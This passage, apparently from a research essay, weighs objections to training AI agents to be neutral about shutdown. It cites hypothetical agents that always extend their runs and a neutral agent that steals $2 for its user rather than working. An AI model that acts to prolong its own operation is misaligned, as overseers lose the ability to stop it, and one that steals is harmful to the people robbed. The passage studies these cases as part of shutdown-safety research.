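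Thorstad's main objection is that neutral agents perform worse. If a short run yields one coin and a long run yields 100, an agent that always extends the run collects 100, while a neutral one averages 50.5. A designer can make this gap as large as they like, and the usefulness measure doesn't capture it because it compares each run only with others of the same length. Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense, which they plan to test. Thornley argues that a neutral agent can still make long-term investments, since it can give up reward now for more later as long as it doesn't give up reward to change its chances of lasting that long. That limits the loss, but the mayor's speechwriter would still score 6.0 on average when it could have scored 6.5.

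Neutral agents can also be reckless. In an example from Thornley, an agent can earn its user $1 by working, with a 1% chance of shutdown afterwards, or $2 by stealing, with a 99% chance. If it isn't shut down, it earns another $100 either way. Working earns $100 on average and stealing $3, but a neutral agent steals, because stealing earns $1 more whether or not shutdown follows. Thornley replies that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to count theft as a cost. This is reasonable if the harm is small and someone notices it in time, but it offers little protection against an irreversible first mistake.

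Finally, neutrality may be as hard to instil reliably as good goals. Thornley and colleagues think it should be easier, because neutrality is a simple property and a designer can measure the length of a run exactly, whereas good behaviour is complex and hard to score. Neutrality did carry over to unfamiliar grids and tasks. But Llama tended not to delay shutdown even when delay improved every outcome, which suggests that a model can learn the wrong behaviour from a simple and accurate reward.
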